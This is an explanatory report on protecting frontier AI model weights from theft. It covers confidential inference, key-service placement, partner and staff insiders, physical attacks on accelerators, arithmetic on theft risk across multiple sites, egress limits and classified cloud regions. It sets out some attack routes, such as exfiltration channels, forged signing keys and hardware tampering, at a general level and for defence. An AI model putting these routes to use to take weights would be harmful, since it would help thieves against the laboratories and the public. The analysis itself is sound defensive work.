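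An accelerator without these features can instead be attached to the main processor's protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", because data travels between the two chips unencrypted. They give Nvidia's H100 as an example of an accelerator with its own protection. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, so Nvidia's features can protect only some copies of its model.

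The paper covers only individual accelerators, not the connections between them. But the accelerators that run a copy of a frontier model constantly exchange intermediate results and sometimes parts of the weights. A laboratory would also have to secure those connections before it could treat the group as one protected machine.

### Whom the laboratory still has to trust

Confidential inference reduces the number of people a laboratory has to trust, but the laboratory still has to trust that the companies making and operating the hardware will protect their signing keys and measure the software correctly. Anyone who obtains the secret key that signs an attestation can forge the signature and make a malicious program look like the approved one.

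The laboratory also has to trust whoever builds the serving program. An attestation shows that the approved program is running, but not that it is safe. If an attacker added hidden code during the build, the hardware will protect the malicious program too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a build process that always produces an identical file from the same source code. The laboratory and the partner can then each build the program and compare the results, so neither has to trust the other's build.

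If engineers find a flaw in a serving program, they must replace it and also tell the key service to reject the old version. Otherwise an attacker could run the old program, pass attestation and exploit the known flaw. A research laboratory that keeps making its serving software faster would have to do this often.

The most important choice for a partner cloud is where to run the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations.

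| Location of the key service | Who might misuse it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's standard key service | The partner, or someone who takes over the laboratory's cloud account | The partner controls both the machines and the keys |
| The laboratory's own machines | Someone who breaks into those machines | The laboratory must build the service securely and protect its connection to the partner |
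| A protected environment alongside the model | Someone who defeats the hardware's protection | It is difficult to build, partly because some environments have no permanent storage |

With the first option, the partner could bypass the rules on its own service and decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this breaks the assurance the system was meant to give. This option is also the most convenient, so a laboratory in a hurry might well choose it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the third option, where the encryption key never leaves the protected hardware. Anthropic has not said which option it uses at its partners' sites, and knowing this would greatly help outsiders judge the risk from the partners' administrators.

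The laboratory can at least log every request for the key and investigate any unexpected ones. For an especially dangerous model, it could keep the key service offline until it needs to start a new copy. That would be awkward for a cloud service that adds and removes copies all day, but easier for an internal fleet that stays about the same size.

Even then, the system covers only inference. A thief could bypass it by taking the weights from an unprotected backup or from unprotected machines used for reinforcement learning.

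### Physical attacks and today's accelerators

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the risks built into the hardware, which the laboratory can't remove with better software. Researchers have published such attacks on confidential-computing hardware. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims only to make reading the protected data "not an economically or logically viable attack". An attack that isn't worth the cost to a criminal could still be worth it to a state with a budget of $1 billion.

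In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues identify two gaps in current accelerators that matter for defending against partner insiders. One is that commercial vendors don't design against physical attacks. A laboratory that uses such a product therefore relies on other protections, such as guards and locked racks, to keep thieves away from the machine. At a partner cloud, the partner normally provides these.

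The other gap is in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300 chips at Colossus 2. Blackwell's memory isolation and its checks on code depend on the protected environment of the server's main processor. If an attacker defeats the main processor's protection, the accelerator's may fail too. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control its own memory and deny the server access to it, even if the server's operator has full privileges.

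They cite Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, as evidence that an accelerator can work without trusting the main processor. A research design is a long way from hundreds of thousands of chips in a data centre, however. The draft also asks for several other features:

- an identity key built into each accelerator during manufacturing, which nobody can copy, so that accelerators can verify each other without trusting the servers
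- encryption of all data on the connections between accelerators
- protection against tampering for the processing cores and memory, because the weights exist there unencrypted
- possibly an automatic response that erases sensitive data when the chip detects tampering

The last two items would help most against a technician with tools but may be the hardest to provide. An accelerator needs heavy cooling and fast connections to its memory, which limits how securely a maker can enclose it. If a chip erases its memory too readily, false alarms would also shut down copies of the model.

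A laboratory can't add these features to chips it already has. Thiergart and colleagues say the features take years to develop and that laboratories must request them while the vendor is still designing the chip. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time for the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Even if they do, an attacker who altered the chips during manufacturing could get around every other protection. The draft therefore calls for laboratories to test a sample of the accelerators before accepting them and to inspect critical hardware for tampering.

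For now, the protection depends heavily on the insider's job at the cloud partner. The table assumes the laboratory has set up confidential inference correctly on current hardware.

| Partner insider | Effect of confidential inference | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator with remote access | Can't read the weights | Could copy the encrypted weights and wait for a way to decrypt them |
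| Operator of the partner's key service | Little, if the laboratory uses that service | Could release the key |
| Technician at the machine | Has to defeat the hardware | Physical attacks, which vendors exclude |
| Executive who can direct all of them | Needs skilled helpers, and more people who might talk | Could give a team time with the machine and hide it in the logs |

The evidence partly supports each side of the 2025 dispute. Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware beneath its cloud servers, supports Karnofsky's view that the weights would be hard for unauthorized people to take. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that Amazon designed it to keep its own operators from accessing customers' data, that an outside firm examined this claim, and that Amazon's service terms include the guarantee. A commenter in the LessWrong thread cited the same system and objected that physical access to a server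 doesn't necessarily let someone read its data.

habryka replied that there was a long history of attacks by people with unlimited access to hardware. Without a public test of the machines that actually run Claude, his case is the more convincing one for a skilled team backed by the partner's executives. For a lone employee with an ordinary job in the data centre, Karnofsky's seems more likely to be right.

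### The laboratory's own people

A laboratory that leaves the cloud still faces a risk from its own insiders. On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department said that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find out which OpenAI executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and would probably meet its ministers. According to the same filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. These are allegations, and nothing in the report suggests that he tried to take the weights.

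According to the same report, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in one repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain the model weights.

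Outsiders have reached this material too. The Indian Express reports that three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model in July to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the main code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps against similar attacks. In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

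In late October, the security start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and gained access to Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of the company's models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the data included business contacts and basic user account records. The accounts differ on how serious the breach was, and Cathedral's chief executive did not respond to Reuters. If Cathedral's claim is true, it may have seen research secrets without entering a data centre.

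Such incidents support the view that a hyperscaler may guard machines better than a young laboratory can. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have for many years run data centres where customers do not trust each other. In a well-run cloud, the technician who replaces a part usually can't log in to the server, and the engineer who can log in is usually somewhere else. A laboratory building its first data centre has to create this separation from scratch while hiring quickly and competing to train the next model. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of AI leaders that "it is more important to them to move fast than to be secure", according to The Indian Express.

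This evidence is one-sided, however. The reported failures at OpenAI and Anthropic involve offices, accounts, code and messages, so we can infer little from them about how well either company would guard a server hall. Hyperscalers also have disloyal employees. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. He took his employer's documents, not a customer's weights, but his case shows that a large and experienced security department does not stop every insider.

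A partner's people add to the insider risk from the laboratory's own staff. Anthropic's engineers can change the serving program or the rules for releasing the key, wherever the machines are. Moving the model to Anthropic's own building would remove Amazon's technicians, but somebody would still have to replace failed chips and guard the doors. Anthropic could, however, choose these people, vet them and set the rules they work under.

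A draft by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels and calls for new background checks at least every 18 months, or every 13 months at the highest level. From the third level up, employees must report foreign contacts. This rule might have covered the OpenAI engineer's alleged contact with a Saudi royal, though someone willing to hide a recorder in a conference room probably wouldn't report such a contact. Thiergart and colleagues say that private companies have limited ability to vet people and that laboratories may need government help.

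Confidential computing can also protect the weights from the laboratory's own staff. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a laboratory may want to keep the weights from its employees from training onward. It could train the model inside protected hardware, or encrypt the finished weights and destroy every unprotected copy. The second method is simpler, but it leaves the weights exposed during training, when the laboratory's researchers have the most reason to work with them.

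## How much protection is lost with each added site?

If a laboratory copies its strongest model to ten equally secure sites, the yearly chance that someone steals it could rise almost tenfold. The increase would be smaller if most thieves got in through systems that all the sites share, and larger if the new sites were less secure than the first. Nobody has published real probabilities of theft, so every percentage in the calculations below is illustrative, and the comparisons between them are more useful than the numbers.

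### What comes with a new site

Each site needs at least one full copy of the weights to serve the model, and a thief needs to steal only one copy. With more sites, the laboratory also has to trust more people. Thiergart and colleagues require two people with the highest clearance to be in the protected area around the clock. That takes 336 working hours per week per site, or more than eight full-time jobs, before allowing for leave. Ten sites would need at least 84 such people.

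This could be too many people. Some of the experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the laboratory cuts the number of people with authorised access to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The two counts aren't quite equivalent, because someone who watches a server room doesn't need permission to read the weights. Still, a laboratory that agrees with the stricter experts would struggle to staff more than two or three sites.

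Each site also has suppliers of cables, cooling and power equipment, and an attacker could tamper with any of these products before installation. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 security experts, lists this among the techniques that defenders neglect. It also lists moving the weights out through the main network, the separate management network or a hidden channel. Every new building has its own set of these routes, and the laboratory has to find and monitor them all.

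The weights arrive encrypted, so each site needs a key or a connection to the service that releases one. Giving each site a different key offers limited protection, because all the sites hold the same model and a thief needs only one site's encrypted copy and its key to get it.

The laboratory must also deliver every new model to every site. At Anthropic's 2026 pace of about one model every two months, nine extra sites would mean about 54 more deliveries a year, and more still if researchers wanted to use unfinished versions. Each delivery gives an attacker a chance to intercept the weights or replace them with an altered copy.

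A laboratory that spreads its work over several partners may also have to secure several chip designs. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium need different serving programs and have different security features. A laboratory that uses all three needs three sets of the SL5 draft's acceptance tests and staff who understand each design. Outside research is of limited help because, as IAPS points out, the designs are proprietary and independent researchers have trouble studying how much the chips leak through their emissions.

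### RAND's advice on copies

RAND's 2024 advice becomes stricter at each security level, but it sets no maximum number of sites. At SL2, a laboratory must either prevent unauthorised copies of the weights or regularly search its network for them. RAND calls centralising the copies a prerequisite for many other controls.

At SL3, the laboratory keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, and may hold separate copies for training, research and production. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each additional full copy, and no more than 20 people can make one. If the laboratory uses a cloud, RAND calls for a network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud, and machines not shared with any other organisation.

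SL4 allows several protected setups, each with its own copy of the model. A setup can be a single device or a whole data centre. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet its requirements for these setups, though "a more boutique service" might. Ten specially built sites could therefore meet SL4, though ten ordinary cloud regions probably would not.

RAND does not seem to have changed this advice. It revised the report in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgements, correct the formatting and expand the appendix on attacks. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to research secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, and said their work builds on the 2024 levels rather than replacing them.

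Weights are easier to protect than research ideas because a laboratory can keep them on a few secured servers. A laboratory that copies its weights to many sites gives up part of that advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, so the laboratory may also expose some of its ideas.

### A simple model of the risk

Suppose each site has the same yearly chance *p* of losing the weights, and what happens at one site has no effect on the others. The chance that a laboratory with *n* sites loses them at least once in a year is:

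*chance of theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p*, each site's yearly chance of theft, is 2%, the chance that the weights are stolen in a given year is 2% with one site and 18.3% with ten. The ten-site figure is slightly below 20% because thieves might succeed at more than one site in the same year, and adding the sites' chances together would count that year more than once. If the chance of theft differs between sites, the laboratory multiplies together each site's chance of keeping the weights safe and subtracts the result from 1. The last column of the table adds a 1% chance of a failure that opens every site at once.

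| Sites | Independent failures only | With a 1% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| One at 2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Two at 2% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| One at 2%, one at 5% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| Ten at 2% | 18.3% | 19.1% |
| One at 2%, nine at 5% | 38.2% | 38.9% |

Adding one weak site, with a risk of 5%, to an original site with a risk of 2% more than triples the total risk. The weak site adds about as much risk as two and a half sites at 2%, so a laboratory that needs more capacity would do better to build two strong sites than to rent one weak one. To keep the total at 2% with ten sites, each would have to be about ten times as secure as the original. That seems very hard, especially if the sites have to share one security budget and the same few experts.

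The risk also depends on how long the weights stay at a site. If a laboratory used ten sites for only two months, to get through a peak in demand, the chance of theft in those two months would be about 3.3%. This figure may understate the risk of short stays, because an attacker who is already inside a site can wait for the weights to arrive. IAPS says that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed hidden in critical American networks for months or years.

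Spies choose their targets, but the formula treats theft as a random accident. An attacker who can make only one attempt will pick the weakest site. In the last row of the table, that attacker has a 5% chance of success, the same as if there were one weak site instead of nine.

An attacker with a billion dollars and several years can probably make more than one attempt, but each attempt might alert the laboratory. If the laboratory has a 10% chance of noticing each one, it has a 65% chance of noticing at least one of ten, and it can then strengthen every site. A careful attacker would therefore probably not try every site. For one strong site and nine weak ones, the risk from this kind of attacker is probably between 5% and 38%.

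### Failures that reach every site

The sites of one laboratory are never fully independent. They usually run the same serving program, check employees' logins through the same identity system and get their keys from the same service. A hacker who breaks into one of these systems from abroad may be able to take the weights from any site, so going from two sites to twenty adds little to this risk.

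The first table adds the shared failure to the other risks. This raises the one-site risk from 2% to 3% but the ten-site risk only from 18.3% to 19.1%, so ten sites are about 6.4 times as risky as one instead of 9.1 times. The effect is clearer if the one-site risk stays at about 2% and only its causes change.

| Risk from shared systems | Risk specific to each site | Total with one site | Total with ten sites |
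|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2.0% | 18.3% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 14.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% | 10.5% |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| 2% | None | 2.0% | 2.0% |

A laboratory loses more protection by adding sites if it worries mostly about bribed technicians and burglars, which puts it near the top of this table. Each building has its own doors, guards and maintenance crews, and a technician at one site can't remove a drive from another, so these risks grow almost in proportion to the number of sites. A laboratory that worries mostly about remote hacking is near the bottom and loses little.

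Data centres have been physically attacked. RAND cites a 2007 news report about masked thieves who stormed a shared data centre in Chicago, and not for the first time. It also cites reporting that Myanmar's military moved in on the country's telecoms companies to spy on citizens, which matters for sites abroad because the host government may be the intruder. IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centres outside the West because of limits on energy and permits, and considers those sites especially vulnerable.

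The best-known shared failure at a cloud company is the theft of a Microsoft signing key, which the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, examined in a 2024 report. In May and June 2023, hackers whom the board linked to China used the key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens, the digital passes that identify users to a server, and anyone who had the key could forge them.

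Microsoft had intended the key only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let passes signed with it also work on company and government accounts. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and Microsoft could not determine how the hackers had obtained the key.

The hackers didn't need to know which data centre held a mailbox, because Microsoft's servers accepted the forged passes regardless. The theft would have worked just as well if Microsoft had stored all the mail in one heavily guarded building. The hackers took email, though, and a forged login would not by itself give anyone a model's weights. It could if the same kind of login let an administrator export the weights or change which programs receive the key.

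If a laboratory's signing keys and key service are its weakest point, it can therefore gain more from protecting them than from closing a site, which doesn't fix them. Each extra partner, however, brings its own identity system and management network. If ten sites at 2% belong to three partners, and each partner has a separate 1% chance of a failure that opens all its sites, the total risk is 20.7%, compared with 19.1% if one partner runs all ten. The number of partners therefore matters for remote attacks, while the number of buildings matters more for physical ones.

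### When different designs help

Using several kinds of chips may be safer, because a flaw in one would not expose every copy. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce general NIST guidance that varied technology protects against failures common to one product, including those that an attacker plants in the supply chain. The guidance adds that variety brings complexity, which can lead to mistakes.

Whether variety helps against theft depends on how the laboratory arranges the parts. Thiergart and colleagues want two encryption devices on each link between facilities, one after the other, so a spy has to defeat both. If each device has a 1% chance of a usable flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both have one is 0.01%.

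Using different types of chips at different sites increases the risk of theft, because a thief needs a flaw in only one type. A thief who finds a flaw in TPUs can take the weights from a site that uses them. If TPUs and GPUs each have a 1% chance of a usable flaw, the chance that at least one has a flaw is almost 2%. Using both therefore roughly doubles the risk from flawed chips, but if the laboratory has to switch off all its TPUs because of a flaw, the GPUs can still serve some of the agents.

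### Dividing the egress limit

Adding sites can slow a thief who copies the model through one site's outgoing channel. In the earlier example, 30,000 agents together sent out 0.3 megabytes per second (MB/s), and a thief who controlled that channel needed 77 days to copy a two-terabyte model. If the laboratory divides the agents equally among ten sites, it can set each site's egress limit at 0.03 MB/s. A thief who controls one site then needs 770 days, a little over two years, and by then the model will probably be out of date.

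A thief who controls all ten sites can copy a different tenth of the model from each and finish in 77 days. The division therefore gives no protection against a failure that opens every site. It also gives none against a technician who carries out a disk. It helps only against someone who takes over the network of one or a few sites and has no other way to move the data.

Spare capacity reduces the benefit, because each site needs a limit above its normal share to be able to take agents from a failed site.

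| Sites | Days to copy through one site, no spare capacity | Days if the others can replace one failed site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | Not possible |
| 2 | 154 | 77 |
| 3 | 231 | 154 |
| 10 | 770 | 693 |

With two sites, each site's limit must be high enough to carry all the traffic if the other fails, so the second site doesn't lengthen the time a thief needs to copy the model. A thief who controls both sites can copy it faster, in about 38 days, because the two limits add up to 0.6 MB/s. The laboratory could avoid this by keeping the limits lower and, when one site fails, raising the other's limit by hand with two people's approval.

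RAND advises laboratories setting output limits to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. A thief may be satisfied with less precise numbers or with only part of the model. That assumption alone would bring the 770 days back down to 77, so the gain from ten sites may not hold.

RAND's own example of an output limit for SL4 is also far stricter. It would let each protected setup send out perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year, which is 100 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. The 30,000 agents would use that up in less than four days. A laboratory would need about 95 sites to bring each one under the limit, and nobody would build that many for security. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and some of its experts doubted that output limits can work at all without severely harming legitimate use.

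Dividing the limit may matter more if the number of agents grows. Ten times as many agents would cut the copying time at a single site from 77 days to 7.7, but spreading them across ten sites would keep it at 77 days per site. So the argument for several sites gets somewhat stronger when one site is running out of chips.

### Sabotage, fire and power cuts

The Foundation for American Innovation describes the data centres that train frontier models as an "unprecedented concentration of value". A laboratory that keeps everything in one of them could lose its whole research effort to a single fire or bomb. In September 2025, a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down hundreds of public services and destroyed a file store that had no backup elsewhere. IAPS also expects sabotage to be one of the aims of states such as China and Russia.

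Security experts disagree about how much availability matters. Thiergart and colleagues list it as a goal of SL5, along with keeping the weights secret and unaltered. RAND ranks the secrecy of the weights well above availability at the same level. It expects staff at that level to leave a critical system down rather than break a rule by connecting an outside device to repair it.

Having several sites protects a laboratory's customers from short outages more than it protects the laboratory's own research. Suppose each site is down 1% of the time. A laboratory with one site has no agents for about three and a half days per year. With three independent sites, it loses all its agents for only about half a minute per year, but it loses a third of them for roughly eleven days. The average amount of lost work is the same, and although customers would notice the difference, researchers could mostly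 run a delayed experiment the next day.

A long outage is more serious. If a saboteur destroys the transformers at the only site and replacements take six months, the laboratory loses half a year of research and training. With three equal sites, it would keep two-thirds of its capacity after losing one. This is the best security argument for more than one site, and it would be stronger for a laboratory racing a rival.

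But it supports two or three sites much better than ten. Going from one site to three cuts the share lost in a single attack from everything to a third, and raises the yearly risk of theft in the simple model from 2% to 5.9%. Going from three to ten cuts the share lost only from a third to a tenth, and raises the risk to 18.3%.

The laboratory can guard against losing the weights without a second serving site by keeping an encrypted backup on disks in a distant vault and storing the key elsewhere. No machine in the vault ever decrypts the weights, so the backup is much less exposed than a site that serves the model all day. After a disaster, the laboratory would still need machines to run the model on, and ordinary rented ones would not meet the same security standard.

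### Moving weights between sealed sites

If a laboratory builds several sealed sites, couriers have to carry each new model to all of them on encrypted disks, because the SL5 draft bans direct network links between weight enclaves.

The egress limit and the risk model both support the ban. A link fast enough to carry a new model would also let large amounts of data leave a site that otherwise lets out almost nothing. It would give an intruder a way from one enclave into the next, so failures at different sites would no longer be independent. With ten linked enclaves, a weakness at any site could put the whole group at risk, including the machines where the laboratory trains its next model.

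Moving weights on disks can be fast. Couriers who drive two terabytes of weights to another site in four hours move an average of 139 MB/s, more than 400 times the egress limit of 0.3 MB/s. The drawbacks are the delay before the weights arrive and the need to guard every trip. A day of transport hardly matters for a model that staff will use for two months.

RAND's 2024 rules for SL5 are stricter than the SL5 draft about what may leave the isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes per month could leave by any route, and the weights could leave only inside a tamper-proof device that runs the model but can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such device at the time. A laboratory that followed these rules could not open a second serving site until somebody built such a device, whereas the SL5 draft lets it use encrypted disks now.

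Longer links still exist in the outer network, which carries the agents' answers between data centres and offices. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can adequately secure these long-distance links against a state, even with several certified encryption devices in a row. They also require hardened pipes with alarms for enclave traffic that leaves the hardened area. A laboratory can install such pipes between neighbouring buildings, but hardly across a continent.

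If the answer to that question is no, a laboratory with distant sites would have an access problem as well as a delivery problem, because researchers in San Francisco might be unable to use agents in Indiana without travelling there. If the answer is yes, it might be possible to relax the ban on links between enclaves, although a fast link would still weaken the egress limit.

The ban affects training most, because chips that train one model together exchange updates constantly and couriers can't keep up. Thiergart and colleagues say that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rules. They suggest one speculative workaround, in which each site does reinforcement learning by itself and couriers carry the accumulated changes to the other sites once a day. Nobody has shown that this works well for a frontier model. Under the draft's rules, extra sealed sites are therefore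 much more useful for running a finished model than for training the next one.

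## Which arrangements lie between one sealed site and many cloud regions?

A laboratory that runs short of chips at its sealed site should probably start by moving other work out, because that frees capacity without adding a copy of the strongest model. If it needs more capacity, it can open a second enclave in its own building or in a closed hall that a partner builds for it, though either could take years. To use a hyperscaler's existing classified government region for its own research instead, a private laboratory would probably need an agreement with the government.

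### Moving other work out of the sealed site

Thiergart and colleagues let lower-risk models run outside the enclave. A laboratory could go further and send customer traffic, weaker models and its agents' experiments to partner clouds. In the earlier illustration, the experiments needed 240,000 chips, more than half of a site like Colossus 2. Moving them would free enough chips for 480,000 more agents at two agents per chip, or 96,000 more at 0.4 agents per chip.

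The experiments are also the hardest part to move, because the SL5 draft keeps them on closed, hardened sites. It treats research software as a critical asset in its own right, since anyone who reads an experiment's code learns what the laboratory is trying. A laboratory following a less demanding standard could rent ordinary machines for experiments that reveal little, such as repeats of published work.

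The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a related policy called differential security. Companies would list all the models they use internally, assess each one, and secure those that pose more risk than their best public model to at least the equivalent of SL4. The list would include models without safety training and models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Companies could also use these models to try out stricter security before extending it to everything else. The essay warns that such plans fail if they ignore the people who have to work under them, and recommends that companies survey their staff first.

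This works well for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which has no customers. It works less well once the laboratory releases the model or a close variant, because copies then sit in partner clouds anyway. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, December 2026) reports a plan to offer frontier AI on customers' own premises, which could put copies of released models in many more buildings.

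Partner clouds already serve customer traffic and weaker models, so moving both from the training site to those clouds could take only months. The move may free less capacity than expected, though, if the training site already serves few customers.

### A second enclave supplied by courier

A second enclave of the same size would double the capacity for serving agents. It would also add one more copy of the weights, which roughly doubles the chance of theft in the simple risk model. Everyone with access would be laboratory staff, but the laboratory would need at least eight more people with the highest clearance.

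Couriers would have to carry the weights there on encrypted disks. How often they travel depends on what the second site does:

- If it only runs finished models, and a new one arrives every two months, couriers make six trips per year.
- If researchers also want to try each week's unfinished version, they make 52.
- If both sites train the same model and exchange their changes once a day, they make 365 round trips.

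Suppose each trip takes two cleared people a full working day. Six trips a year would take 12 working days, which is trivial, while 365 would take 730, or more than three full-time jobs. A laboratory could staff even that. The greater problem is that training moves much faster than a courier. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, 44,000 chips took almost five minutes to generate the text for one update, so they would get through nearly 300 updates between daily deliveries. A run of a thousand updates would finish after only three exchanges. The copies of the model at the two sites would diverge between deliveries, and nobody knows how well a frontier model would learn this way.

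A second enclave is therefore best used for finished models. The laboratory could keep training and the newest versions at the first site and run most of its research agents at the second.

Building one from nothing is slow. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, transformers, switchgear, generators and specialised cooling equipment can each take more than 24 months to arrive. SpaceXAI built Colossus 2 faster than that, so a company that already has equipment, or can pay for earlier delivery, may build much faster too. The security features add to the work. The draft requires the walls, floor and ceiling to form a windowless barrier that stays unbroken wherever a pipe or cable passes through. Architects have to plan for this from the start in a building that draws hundreds of megawatts and needs cooling to match.

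### A closed hall in a partner's data centre

The SL5 draft does not require a laboratory to own the building. A partner could set aside one hall, build it to the same standard and keep other tenants out. The partner would supply power, cooling and technicians, while the laboratory controlled the doors, the egress limit and the service that releases the key to the weights. At Colossus 2's power per chip, a 50 MW hall would hold about 23,000 accelerators. That is enough for about 46,000 agents at two agents per chip, or 9,300 at 0.4 agents per chip.

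Cloud companies are already doing something similar for the government. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave would work with the defence contractor Leidos to run its AI cloud inside data centres accredited for intelligence secrets. The SL5 draft adapts the construction rules for such data centres, so some builders can already meet them. But an ordinary laboratory would have to certify its hall itself.

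The partner's technicians would still need to enter the hall. If 5% of its accelerators failed each year (an illustrative figure), technicians would make about three repairs per day, each watched by the laboratory's escorts. Escorting every repair would be a lot of work, but nobody from the partner would be alone with the hardware.

Builders are another risk, since they could hide a device in a wall before the laboratory takes over. The draft calls for suppliers to pass their security obligations down to subcontractors. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished online list of the standard's requirements, includes an optional set of controls called "Distrust Construction Firms". A laboratory that rents a hall would have good reason to select it.

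It is less clear how to separate the hall from the rest of the building. Other tenants may use the same power, cooling and fire-suppression systems, and someone who measures the power line can learn something about what the computers are doing. Thiergart and colleagues list shared building services as an open question. If the final standard requires a separate building for each enclave, the laboratory would have to rent the whole building instead of a hall.

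A hall could be ready sooner than a new site because the partner already has the land and the grid connection. One or two years seems plausible if the partner changes the plans for a building already under construction, though no laboratory has published a schedule for such a project. If the laboratory trains in the partner's building and seals it, the hall is its first enclave and doesn't add another copy of the model.

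### Classified government regions

Amazon has run clouds with no internet connection for over a decade. Maruccia's *Amazon is building a massive $50 billion AI cloud* reports that Amazon opened a region for Top Secret work in 2014 and one for Secret work in 2017, and had added a second of each by 2025. The US nuclear weapons agency also developed a cloud with Amazon to hold some of its nuclear secrets and connect its laboratories, plants and production sites, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*.

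Contractors can now use some of this capacity for their own classified work, through a service Amazon launched on 30 June 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). They previously had to build separate systems on their own premises, according to Infobae's *AWS invertirá USD 1.000 millones para llevar inteligencia artificial a la seguridad* (2026). Now they can connect to Amazon's isolated environment over private links from their existing secure offices.

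The service has a provisional authorisation at Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Defense Department's standard for clouds that handle Secret information, according to MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives*. Secret is the middle of the three American classification levels. The *SL5 Control Catalog* lists the four parts of IL6: the strictest level of the government's general cloud programme, rules for national security systems, extra rules for classified information, and the Defense Department's own additions.

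SL5 starts from IL6, changes some of its choices and adds controls. Thiergart and colleagues plan to set out the exact differences in a later version. An IL6 authorisation would therefore give a laboratory a good base for SL5 but would not be enough to meet it. IL6 covers the protection of Secret data in general, and authorisation does not establish that a cloud has an egress limit sized for model weights or accelerators that block access from their host server.

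A classified region has two advantages that are hard to get elsewhere. The government can vet people more thoroughly than any company can, and it can supply link encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency (NSA). Thiergart and colleagues rate the NSA-certified devices above the commercial ones in their draft. They suggest a classified contract as one way to get government vetting.

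#### How many chips, and for whom

Amazon does not publish how many accelerators its classified regions have now, and the best figure is for planned capacity. ExecutiveBiz's *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* reports that Amazon and Nvidia plan to install 100,000 GPUs for government work at IL6 and above. That is equal to only about 5% of the 2 million Nvidia GPUs Amazon is adding worldwide in 2027 and 2028.

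If a laboratory had all 100,000 chips, it could serve 200,000 agents at two per chip, or 40,000 at 0.4 per chip. But the government is buying the chips for its own use, and a laboratory might get a tenth of them. With 10,000 chips, it could serve only 4,000 agents at the lower ratio, far fewer than Anthropic already runs.

Amazon has announced up to $50 billion for nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new government capacity, with construction due to start in 2026. At the end of June, the 1.3 gigawatts was still a goal. It would be enough for about 600,000 accelerators at Colossus 2's power per chip. The total includes GovCloud, which is for sensitive but mostly unclassified work, and Amazon has not said how it will divide the capacity.

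The eligibility rules are a greater obstacle than the number of chips. MeriTalk reports that the new service is open to members of the National Industrial Security Program, the government's program for companies that handle classified information. A company normally needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor its membership. The service is also meant for classified work, and a laboratory's unreleased model is only a trade secret unless the government classifies it.

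Membership would solve only part of the problem. Americans hold almost all US security clearances, but the laboratories recruit researchers from all over the world, so some of the best people might be unable to use the strongest model or even see its output. A cloud region also normally consists of several data centres, so the laboratory would have to keep its weights in only one of them to meet the SL5 draft's single-facility rule.

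Amazon says government agencies will be able to use Claude in these regions. This shows that Anthropic's models can run there, but the company would probably need a special agreement to use the regions for its own research. In return, the government might ask for access to the model or a say in the research.

### Proposals for government help

The most detailed plan comes from Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Sella Nevo was the lead author of RAND's 2024 report. He proposes a programme of two to three years under the White House, in which the government would build secure data centres in three steps:

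1. The Defense and Energy Departments and the government's AI standards centre study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, including whether existing sites could be converted.
2. The Defense or Energy Department builds small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch.
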